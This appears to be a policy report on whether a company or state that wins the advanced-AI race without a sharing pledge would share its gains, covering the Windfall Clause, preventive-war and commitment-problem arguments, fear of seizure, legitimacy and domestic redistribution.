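# Why an AI leader that signed no sharing pledge might still share its gains after winning

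## Sharing pledges, and what it means to win without having signed one

Several companies and at least two states are racing to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically or militarily important work at least as well as people. The winner could collect enormous profits and gain a good deal of power over everyone else. Some researchers have therefore proposed sharing pledges, which are commitments to share part of the gains, made ex ante (before anyone knows who has won), when the chance of having to honor them still looks small. But the winner may be a company or state that never made a pledge. What it does with its gains then depends on its motives ex post (after the win). It may share because it fears other powers or needs their consent, because its own public presses it to, or because its founders want to.

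Sharing pledges respond to the worry that AI will concentrate wealth. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) give three reasons it might. Machines that replace workers move income from wages to the owners of capital. Software costs a lot to build and almost nothing to copy, which favours a few very large firms. And a general-purpose model makes data from one business useful in another, so a firm gains by expanding into neighbouring markets. They acknowledge that economists disagree about these claims, and that there might be many separate monopolies if AI skills transfer badly between fields. Ordinary commerce may also spread much of the benefit on its own. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that people in most countries can already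 use the leading chatbots.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company voluntarily commits to donate part of its profits if they ever grow larger than any company's have been. The other party is a "distributor", a separate organisation that receives the money and spends it for the general good. The trigger is annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries, because a fixed dollar figure would mean much less if AI made the world economy several times larger. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "windfall" as starting at about 1% of gross world product.

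They offer a schedule of payments as an illustration, not a final proposal. The dollar column below is based on last year's world output of $118 trillion, a World Bank figure reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | The same band in dollars | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $118 billion | 0% |
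| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

The rates are marginal, as in an income tax. Suppose a signatory makes a $2 trillion profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $118 billion, 1% on the next $1.062 trillion ($10.62 billion), and 20% on the remaining $820 billion ($164 billion). It pays $174.62 billion in total, a little under 9% of its profit. The 2020 report applies the same calculation to an imagined 2060, with a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, and the payment is $488.12 billion.

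When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they knew of one firm, Saudi Aramco, with profits large enough for the 1% band, and of none in history that had reached the 20% band. The 1% band is still useful because small early payments get the signatory and the distributor used to the arrangement, and a court could later treat those payments as evidence that the signatory meant to be bound.

A promise of this kind costs little if made early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning that 2060 profit and then owing $488.12 billion every year for ever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the present cost of signing at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave away. This estimate is low because they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion, which a large technology company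 could still afford.

The low expected cost of signing early also matters in law. Most big American companies are governed by Delaware corporate law, which lets directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, courts have looked to the tax code's ceiling on deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should assess the Clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. A company that never signed could not use this argument. If its directors wanted to give away a fifth of a windfall after the win, they would be approving a gift whose full size was already known. How much that would hinder them is uncertain, since no American court has struck down a corporate gift in modern times.

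There are two reasons to doubt that the eventual winner would have signed the Clause, both raised by its proponents. Directors owe a duty to shareholders, so a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises; O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason. Investors may also prefer firms that haven't signed, because those firms can offer higher returns, and capital would then move to them. The suggested remedy is to pay the distributor in shares and let the company sell newer shares with a better claim on the windfall. That reassures new investors, but a company that keeps issuing such shares can shrink the distributor's portion until little of it remains. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid perverse incentives.

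### The uncommitted leader

An uncommitted leader is a company or state that reaches advanced AI first without having signed a sharing pledge. Companies and states differ in who has authority over them.

A government can tax a company, regulate it or expropriate it (take its gains or assets by law or by force), and its courts can hold the company to its contracts. O’Keefe and colleagues give a small historical example of a company that had a windfall but no pledge. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from the atomic bomb project that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to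 the size of the profits.

A state has no government over it, so if a great power signs a treaty and then changes its mind, no court can make it comply. The remaining pressures on it are its reputation, its voters and whatever other states can do to it. Dennis and colleagues call the countries that host the most advanced developers "frontier AI states", and in January 2025 they counted chiefly the United States and China. The line between company and state could also blur, since a government might take over the winning firm or come to depend on it.

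Outsiders are people and states that are neither owners nor citizens of the winner. If the winner is a company, its citizens are those of the country that governs it. The distinction matters because a winner can share generously at home and give nothing abroad.

### What there is to share, and how sharing differs from selling

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. They divide it into three kinds. The first is development resources, meaning computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to build the models. The second is access to finished systems through applications, interfaces that let other firms' software call a model, or models that anyone may download. The third is money from company profits or taxes.

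Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the same report, give examples of each. Governments could pool computing power as European states pool equipment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Companies could charge less in poorer countries. An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends across borders. These kinds of sharing differ a good deal in what the winner gives up. Handing over chips and training methods lets recipients build their own systems, which spreads a technology with military uses and shortens the winner's lead. Giving access to AI preserves the lead but leaves recipients dependent on a supplier who can withdraw it. Money gives recipients the most freedom in how they use it, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on foreign AI. A winner that wants to stay ahead therefore has good reason to share money first.

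Outsiders may also want a say in which systems the winner builds, who may use them, and for what. This is harder to give than money, and the Windfall Clause does not provide for it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme spreads profits but leaves control of the technology in private hands, so even a distributor paid in shares would have no votes. Dennis and colleagues treat representation for low- and middle-income countries in AI governance as a goal in its own right, and they warn that powerful states could use the flow of benefits to coerce recipient countries.

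In this report, a winner shares when outsiders receive something on better terms than its ordinary commercial interest would have set. A clinic that would have paid $100 for a diagnosis and pays $20 is $80 better off, but an ordinary sale like this doesn't count, because then every monopolist with customers would be sharing. Lower prices in poor countries often don't count either, because a firm whose copies cost next to nothing can earn more by charging less where incomes are low. Supplying a service below cost does count. So does money that a winner hands over out of fear, since the definition depends on the terms and not the motive. Aid in exchange for political support is a borderline case, because the giver forgoes money but gets something else in return. It counts here as sharing, but conditional on that support.

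American policy under Donald Trump has so far leaned towards selling AI. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, telling Congress that he wanted American AI to become "a default AI of the world", an aim a country can pursue while charging full price.

### Three degrees of victory

"Winning" covers very different situations, and a winner's reasons to share change with them.

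A company has a contested lead when it has the best AI systems but rivals could soon catch up. Those rivals are months or perhaps a year or two behind, and the leader's customers, engineers and allies can go elsewhere if it treats them badly.

With a dominant lead, no rival can catch up in the foreseeable future, and the leader collects most of the gains. Others could still stop it if they were willing to accept the losses. A government could seize a dominant company. Other states could form a balancing coalition (weaker states that combine against the strongest one) and cut a dominant state off from materials, trade or territory. A state far ahead in AI still has only a dominant lead if its enemies could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons.

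A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could stop its holder. If the holder is a company, even its own government would have to be unable to stop it. The size of the lead also matters for pledges that a winner did sign. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company owing money under the Clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, able to outspend opponents in court, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten the officials meant to enforce the contract. This is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a promise believable because it will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

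The three are hard for a leader to tell apart. It may believe its advantage is decisive when its rivals do not. The size of its profits doesn't settle the question, because a firm earning 2% of world output may still have to obey tax authorities.

### Who has promised what by late 2026

None of the promises AI companies have made so far is a Windfall Clause. The oldest are statements of purpose. As Dennis and colleagues record, "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and Google DeepMind describes its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Neither specifies a sum, a date or a recipient. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake, but it has since changed its structure. Fortune (2026) reports that its nonprofit foundation now appoints every director.

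Anthropic has gone furthest in putting a number on its promise. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the value rose tenfold and the board approved all five additions, the fund would hold about 15%. Mint reports that the company has since issued the fund about 847 million shares, which would be worth some $63 billion at the article's assumed listing price of $74. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* puts the total at roughly 20% of the company by including the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations. Mint notes that the founders' pledges are non-binding.

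The fund already holds shares, whereas Anthropic would owe nothing under the Clause today, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion and payments begin only at $118 billion in profit. But on the $2 trillion profit worked through above, a 5% holding would have a claim on at most $100 billion, against $174.62 billion under the Clause. The larger difference is who can enforce the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues make the distributor a separate party to the contract. Anthropic owns its fund outright, its board decides on additions, and it has yet to publish governance rules. The recipients are also undecided, though the company mentions nonprofits and payments to "specific populations". If Anthropic won, it would therefore have committed some of its gains but not most of them.

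OpenAI has proposed sharing its equity but, unlike Anthropic, has not committed to it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5%, for a Public Wealth Fund that would pass AI returns on to citizens. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, promised in October to give one share of his company SpaceX to "every kid in America" next year. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) values that at about $10.7 billion and notes that he gave no details. Neither Altman's idea nor Musk's would give anything to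 people outside the United States.

The four undertakings in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not deal with profits, shares or access for other countries. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework, not a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the undertakings, which concern whether AI systems behave as intended: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

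Governments write more about prosperity, mostly as something that trade will bring. In the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the American AI action plan, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the large economies issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with AI's promise for factories, growth and small firms. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a group of governments affirm their commitment to "mutual prosperity" and expect growth at every level of the AI supply chain, with rising demand for energy and critical minerals. On this account, a country gains by selling something the supply chain needs.

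## The case from self-interest: a winner shares to avoid attack, seizure and resistance

A winner that has promised nothing and cares about nobody else may still share if keeping all its gains would put them at risk. Other states might attack it or sabotage its data centres, its own government might seize it, and people abroad who resent its position might make that position harder to maintain. Such a winner would be sharing in exchange for safety, so the amount it shares would depend on how much danger it faces and how much of that danger sharing would remove.

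### How much a selfish winner would pay

A simple formula gives the most that such a winner should be willing to share. It is an illustration, and the probabilities are invented. Count the winner's gains as 1. If it shares nothing, it has a chance p0 of losing everything, so on average it keeps 1 − p0. If it shares a fraction s, the chance of losing everything falls to p1, and on average it keeps (1 − p1)(1 − s). Sharing leaves it better off when (1 − p1)(1 − s) is larger than 1 − p0, which works out as:

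s < (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

| Chance of losing everything without sharing (p0) | Chance with sharing (p1) | Most that is worth sharing (s) | The same share of a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | $316 billion |
| 13.3% | 5% | 8.7% | $175 billion |
| 5% | 2% | 3.1% | $61 billion |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | $20 billion |

The second row matches the Windfall Clause, under which a signatory would owe $174.62 billion on a profit of that size. So a selfish winner would give as much as a signatory only if the gift removed about eight percentage points of risk. These amounts are the most a selfish winner would give. It would choose the smallest gift that reduced the risk by the same amount, and would add another 1% of its gains only if that removed roughly another percentage point of risk.

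The formula assumes a winner that cares only about its average outcome, but most owners are more cautious. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, so that satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, the ceiling in the top row rises from 16% to 29%. A state may also lose much more than its gains from AI. If a war would also destroy cities worth nine times those gains, removing a 1% chance of war is worth 10% of the gains. This is probably the best selfish argument for generosity between nuclear powers, but it works only if the gift itself prevents the war.

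### Why rivals might strike first

Wars are costly for both sides, so it is puzzling that states don't settle instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why even states that calculate their interests correctly may fight. First, they may misjudge each other, because each has reason to bluff about its strength and resolve. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both see a deal they prefer to war but fail to make it because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

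In an invented example, two states have 1,000 to divide, of which 100 arrives this year and 900 in later years. They are evenly matched today, so in a war each would have an even chance of taking everything, and each would lose 100 in the fighting. The trailing state therefore expects 400 from attacking now (half of 1,000, minus the 100 lost). Next year the leader will have advanced AI and would almost certainly win any war, so the trailing state could no longer demand anything. The leader can hand over all of this year's 100 and still be 300 short of what the trailing state expects from attacking. It would be willing to promise the other 300 out of its later gains, because that would leave it with 600, against the 400 it expects from a war. But the trailing state foresees that the leader will have no reason to keep this promise once it has advanced AI, so it attacks now.

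Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, to keep the peace, a state that is weak now but rising must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could get by using its present strength. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising state will want to break that promise later.

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* names commitment problems as the larger of Fearon's two causes of war in a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). People who want the United States to race claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, a rival that believes the claim has good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the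 project is finished, and might hope that a limited strike would not lead to full-scale war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, write that a preventive attack, made to avoid facing a stronger enemy later, may be the trailing country's last hope.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this danger could keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe the possible steps in order of severity:

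- Spies learn what a rival's developers are doing.
- Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of its models.
- Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems of data centres or nearby power plants.
- Missiles hit the data centres themselves.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself. Data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at them. If they are right, no state can gain a dominant lead unless its rivals tolerate it, and the leader would have to offer them something in return. Rivals would probably ask for inspections before money. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they can tell a dangerous project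 from an ordinary commercial one.

There are good reasons to think the danger is smaller than this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible. He says that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. He also thinks neither would know when to strike, since he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that China's leaders may be happy to let the Americans win the race and then adopt the technology faster. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation. A rival that expects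 its nuclear weapons to keep it safe has less to fear from losing the race. It therefore has less reason to strike first, and the leader has less reason to share its gains to prevent an attack.

Preventive attacks happen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions the American air strikes on the Iranian nuclear programme in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but didn't. An American or Chinese AI leader would be a nuclear power, so rivals are more likely to respond with quiet sabotage than with missiles. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top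 of the range and work by Zachary Burdette near the bottom.

A leader can also make itself safer without sharing. Mazarr recommends formal mutual promises not to attack AI projects, as well as dispersed data centres, stronger defences and spare capacity. A more aggressive leader could attack first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to others. A selfish winner will share only if sharing serves its interests better than these alternatives.

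### How a guaranteed share would lower the danger

In the example above, the war happens because the trailing state can't rely on receiving 300 later. If a third of the later gains were held where the leader couldn't take them back, waiting would be worth as much to the trailing state as attacking. This would leave the leader 200 better off than a war would, so it would have a selfish reason to arrange it. The amount needed to prevent a war also depends on how likely an attack today would be to succeed. If the trailing state had a one-in-five chance of success instead of one in two, it would expect only 100 from attacking, and this year's money would be enough to buy it off.

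It is hard to put gains out of the leader's reach. Patell and Guest look closely at the same difficulty with a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that an aggressive government would willingly accept any loss that it would suffer regardless of what it did later, in order to look harmless until it was strong enough to attack. So the loss has to depend on what the government does after it wins. They suggest escrow, in which an independent third party holds American assets and the United States forfeits them if it breaks its word.

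A deposit that looks enormous today may be small next to a winner's gains. If those gains came to a tenth of current world output each year, or $11.8 trillion, a deposit of $500 billion would equal about 15 days of them. Few governments would agree to deposit even that much now.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The same arrangement could back a promise to share the gains, since a host that stopped receiving its payments could switch off the chips. Washington might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its other target at the same time, which is harder than attacking one of them. This security would probably be incomplete, but Patell and Guest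 think it may be enough, since rivals who are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the leader would abuse it, need less reassurance before they decide not to attack.

An uncommitted leader can gain safety by sharing only while its lead is clear enough for rivals to worry about losing and they can still hurt it. It may see no reason to share before rivals reach that point. Katzke and Futerman note that any attack would have to come before superintelligence exists, because a weapon that rivals could still deter would not give a decisive advantage. Sharing for safety therefore has to happen while the lead is contested or dominant but not yet decisive, and that period may be short.

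Weaker states may also be able to threaten the leader by forming a balancing coalition, if together they control something it needs, such as chipmaking machines, important minerals or large markets. That gives the leader a reason to share with some of them, but not all. Suppose ten states could hurt the leader only if at least eight acted together. Sharing with three in return for their staying out would be enough to prevent this, and a selfish leader would choose the three that asked for least. The other seven would get nothing, even though they were part of the threat that gave the leader a reason to share.

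### Seizure by the winner's own government

A company, unlike a state, can be punished by its own government, and China's technology firms show how companies may respond to that risk. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted a share sale that would have raised about $34 billion for Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its dominant position. Nine days after that, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, set aside 50 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) for social projects.

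The pressure grew over the summer. In July the government banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit, and the largest tutoring firms lost more than half their market value in a day. On 17 August Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called on high earners and businesses to give more back to society, under the slogan "common prosperity". Within two days Tencent had doubled its commitment, to 100 billion yuan. A week after the meeting Pinduoduo, another online retailer, pledged 10 billion yuan of its profits to farming. On 2 September Alibaba said it would spend 100 billion yuan ($15.5 billion) on common prosperity by 2025.

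Alibaba's pledge was more than five times its fine and about two-thirds of its profit for the year to March 2021. Spread over five years, it comes to about 13% of that profit each year, close to the ceiling in the top row of the table above. That may be a coincidence, and nobody outside the company knows what odds its managers had in mind.

The timing is strong evidence that the companies gave out of fear. It is harder to tell how much of the money was a gift. Officials said donations should be voluntary, and some of Alibaba's 100 billion yuan looks like ordinary business spending, such as investment in technology and help for small firms selling abroad.

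It is also unclear whether the money made anyone safer. Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, gave shares worth about $2.3 billion to his own foundation in June 2021, but the regulator still fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan that October. Alibaba and Tencent kept their businesses, but might have done so without paying. The tutoring companies had no chance to protect themselves by donating, because the government objected to the business itself. An AI company could be in the same position if its government wanted control of the models more than a share of the profits. Patell and Guest expect that the American government might buy strategic capabilities from AI companies or become more closely tied to them, and a donation would do little to prevent that.

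Almost all of the Chinese money was for people in China, including farmers, small businesses, rural clinics and delivery workers, so it barely counts as sharing under the definition used here, which requires outsiders to receive something. This follows from the motive, because a company that fears seizure will pay whoever could seize it. Union Minière did the same in 1946, when it offered its cheque to the government of the colony where it mined. OpenAI's idea of giving equity to American sovereign funds would also benefit the government with power over the company, whatever the reason for proposing it. Voters can press the same government to take a share through taxes or dividends, which is a separate motive from fear of seizure.

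A company's fear of seizure benefits outsiders only if it has assets abroad that a foreign government could take. A company with large data centres in the Gulf or India has reason to keep those governments happy, and might offer them cheap access or a share of revenue. A company that keeps its chips at home and sells its services over the internet has much less to lose, although a foreign government could still block its sales.

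### Legitimacy as a way to save money

A winner that is safe from attack and seizure may still find its position hard to maintain. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry makes this argument in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars built a new international order after 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. In his account, a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or build an order that they accept as legitimate. To dominate, the winner has to watch everyone and punish each act of defiance. An accepted order takes less effort, because most states follow the rules most of the time without being forced or paid.

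To win that acceptance, the leading state has to limit itself, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. It joins institutions that give weaker states a regular say and make its own behaviour more predictable. In return, those states take part in the order and follow its rules. The weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and institutions make both less likely. The winner knows that its advantage will shrink as others recover, and institutions can preserve some of what it wants after that happens. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this kind of bargain because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

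The formula can also include this saving. Suppose that holding its position by force would cost a winner 10% of its gains every year, and that holding it with other states' consent would cost 4%. The winner could then share up to 6% a year and be no worse off, even if nobody could ever take the gains away. Legitimacy is therefore the only self-interested motive that could still apply if the winner had a very large lead. It is also the only one likely to give outsiders some influence over the winner's decisions, which the Windfall Clause doesn't offer. Ikenberry's winners, for example, gave up some freedom of action as well as money.

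Ikenberry assumes that coercion is expensive and that the winner expects its advantage to fade, and both assumptions may fail for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable and change its leverage abroad. If such tools cut the yearly cost of ruling by force from 10% of the gains to 5%, consent would be worth only 1%. A state that expects to stay ahead for good also has no future weakness to insure against. Patell and Guest suggest that even then the leader would lose something by ruling as a global tyrant when it could out-innovate everyone and keep its reputation, but they doubt that this loss alone would make it keep its promises.

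Ikenberry argues that a bigger gap in power after a war makes this kind of settlement more likely, because the winner can offer more and the others have more to fear. His strongest case is the United States after 1945, which also gave away large sums through the Marshall Plan. But Washington then faced the Soviet Union and needed allies, and critics such as Randall Schweller have argued that this threat explains American restraint better than any bargain over institutions. If they are right, the United States was building a coalition to balance a rival, and a winner without a serious rival would be less generous.

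### Does sharing arm future rivals?

An obvious objection to buying off rivals is that it makes them stronger. Mueller writes that sharing technology and being open about its development may reduce a rival's suspicion but will also tend to increase the rival's ability to attack. Money has a similar effect, since a government can spend it on chips or missiles. Suppose two countries each have an economy of 100, and AI adds 100 to one of them. If the winner keeps everything, its economy is twice the size of its rival's. If it gives the rival 16, the ratio falls to about 1.6 (184 to 116).

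The formula can account for this, because p1 should include any new danger the gift creates. If sharing lowers the risk from 20% to 5% but adds three percentage points by strengthening the rival, p1 is 8% and the ceiling falls from about 16% to 13%. If it adds fifteen points, the gift doesn't lower the risk at all, and a selfish winner won't make it. This danger therefore reduces what a winner would share, and whether it rules sharing out depends on what the winner gives and to whom.

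Some gifts are much safer than others. Medicines, disaster forecasts and AI systems built for a single purpose, such as diagnosing disease, do little for an army. The leader can also share more general AI systems and withdraw access if a recipient turns hostile. Mueller observes that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing but depend on good behaviour. A share in the winner's profits meets both conditions, because a state that bombs the winner's data centres destroys its own income. A lump sum gives the winner no further hold on the recipient once it is paid.

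The safest gifts may do little to keep the peace, though. Cheap medicine will not make a state that fears conquest feel safe, and the leader may be unable to give that state the security it wants without giving up its lead. Goldstein and Salib accept this and propose equality between the United States and China. The two countries would merge two of their best AI companies into a single laboratory, and each country would receive its own version of every model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader can bring its rival up to its own level at any time. The two governments would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips. Neither country could then dominate the other.

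This would meet the fear directly, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. But the leader would have to give up its victory. A state that thought it could lose the race might accept that, but one that had already won and was confident it could defend itself would have no selfish reason to agree.

### Who would get a share, and when it would stop

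A selfish winner would share less the larger its victory. While the lead is contested, the risk of losing everything (p0) may be high enough to justify sharing 10% or more. With a dominant lead, the risk might be only a few percent, and so would the share. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage faces almost no risk. It would share at most 1% if p0 is 1%, and at most 0.1% if p0 is 0.1%, plus up to whatever it saved by ruling with consent.

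A larger victory will probably bring larger total gains, so a smaller percentage could still be a large amount of money. For example, 1% of $11.8 trillion is $118 billion, while 10% of $1 trillion is $100 billion. But the winner would give only as much as it needed to remove the risk, even if that was just $10 billion.

The winner would share with those who can hurt it. A country that has no missiles, skilled hackers or chip factories, and none of the winner's assets on its territory, can't change the winner's chance of losing everything. For such a country p0 and p1 are the same, so the formula gives a share of zero however poor the country is. In 1994, for example, the United States agreed to arrange two nuclear reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year for North Korea, in return for a freeze on plants that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Many countries were as poor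 as North Korea and got no such deal. The deal collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, so the payments didn't remove the danger for good. Such payments can also encourage other governments to become dangerous enough to be paid.

Fearon thinks the main danger from advanced AI may be that individuals and small groups gain access to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. If so, a laboratory in any country could threaten the winner, giving the winner selfish reasons to pay for disease surveillance and secure laboratories almost everywhere. Some of that money would help poor countries a good deal, but the winner would choose projects by how much they protected it. It would sooner pay to detect a new virus in a poor country than to treat the malaria that kills people there every year.

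## The case from domestic politics: a winner's own public makes it share

A company that wins the AI race may be safe from foreign attack, but its own country can still tax it, even without a pledge or any goodwill from the company. In a democracy, voters have to elect a government that wants to do this, and they can do so again at the next election. This is probably the best reason to expect a leader that signed no pledge to share some of its gains at home. It is a much weaker reason to expect the leader to share them abroad.

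### Why voters would want a share

The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained in 1981 why majorities might vote for redistribution. Suppose a government takes 10% of everyone's income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts, so anyone who earns less than the average gains. A voter who earns $50,000 where the average is $80,000 pays $5,000 and gets back $8,000. If advanced AI doubles the average to $160,000 by enriching its owners, and her pay stays the same, her gain rises from $3,000 to $11,000. If AI also takes her job and leaves her with $20,000, her gain rises to $14,000. Voters like her therefore benefit more from taxing a winner that keeps more for itself.

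Voters have demanded less than this theory predicts. Income inequality in the United States has grown a good deal since 1980, yet the top rate of federal income tax has fallen from 70% to 37%. Many voters distrust the government with money or dislike taxes. Still, one company with trillion-dollar profits would make an easier political target than several million well-paid professionals, especially if people blamed it for their job losses.

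### Why British elites gave away the vote

The rich can also offer money before anyone takes it, but the offer may not last. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the rich men who controlled nineteenth-century parliaments let poorer men vote, knowing that poorer men would tax them. They argue that the elite feared revolution and faced a commitment problem. It could promise to keep paying the poor, but the poor knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed.

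In their model a rich minority holds power, and a poor majority can overthrow it at any time. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, and in most years the loss would be so large that nobody tries. Occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, revolution becomes worthwhile. The elite can then tax itself and pay the poor, or it can give them the vote, which it cannot take back. Taxes have a ceiling, because above a certain rate people move their work to places where the government can't tax it.

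An invented example shows why money may not be enough. Eighty poor people earn 50 a year each, twenty rich people earn 300 each, and tax is capped at 40%. If the poor could vote, they would tax everyone at 40% every year and split the proceeds equally among all 100 people, leaving each poor person with 70 and each rich person with 220. A revolution that destroyed 48% of the economy would give each poor person 65 a year and the rich nothing.

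Suppose unrest comes in one year out of ten. The elite can offer the full 70 this year, but in most later years the poor will be back to 50. If they count each year as worth 90% of the one before it, the offer is worth about as much as a steady 54 a year, so they would rather revolt and get 65. The elite therefore grants the vote, which is worth 70 a year to the poor, because it would keep 220 a year under democracy and nothing after a revolt. If unrest came in eight years out of ten, the same offer would be worth about 66 a year, so the poor would accept it and the elite would keep its power. The elite has to grant the vote when unrest is too rare for the poor to count on future payments.

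The boundary between those two outcomes depends on the numbers and on what poor people expect. They might take the money now if they expected to get the vote the next time unrest broke out. In the example, that would be worth about 61 a year, which is still too little for them to accept, but with other numbers the elite could use such an offer to put off reform. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to their article. The basic point, that people discount payments they expect to stop, holds wherever the boundary lies.

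Britain is their most detailed case. Riots broke out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, opposed universal suffrage and said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. A sharp economic slump and new campaigning leagues followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. In 1867 Parliament added about 1.1 million voters to the existing 1.4 million, which gave working men a majority in every urban constituency.

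The sharing took place over several decades. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. It's hard to imagine the Parliament of 1867 offering all this as a one-off concession to calm unrest.

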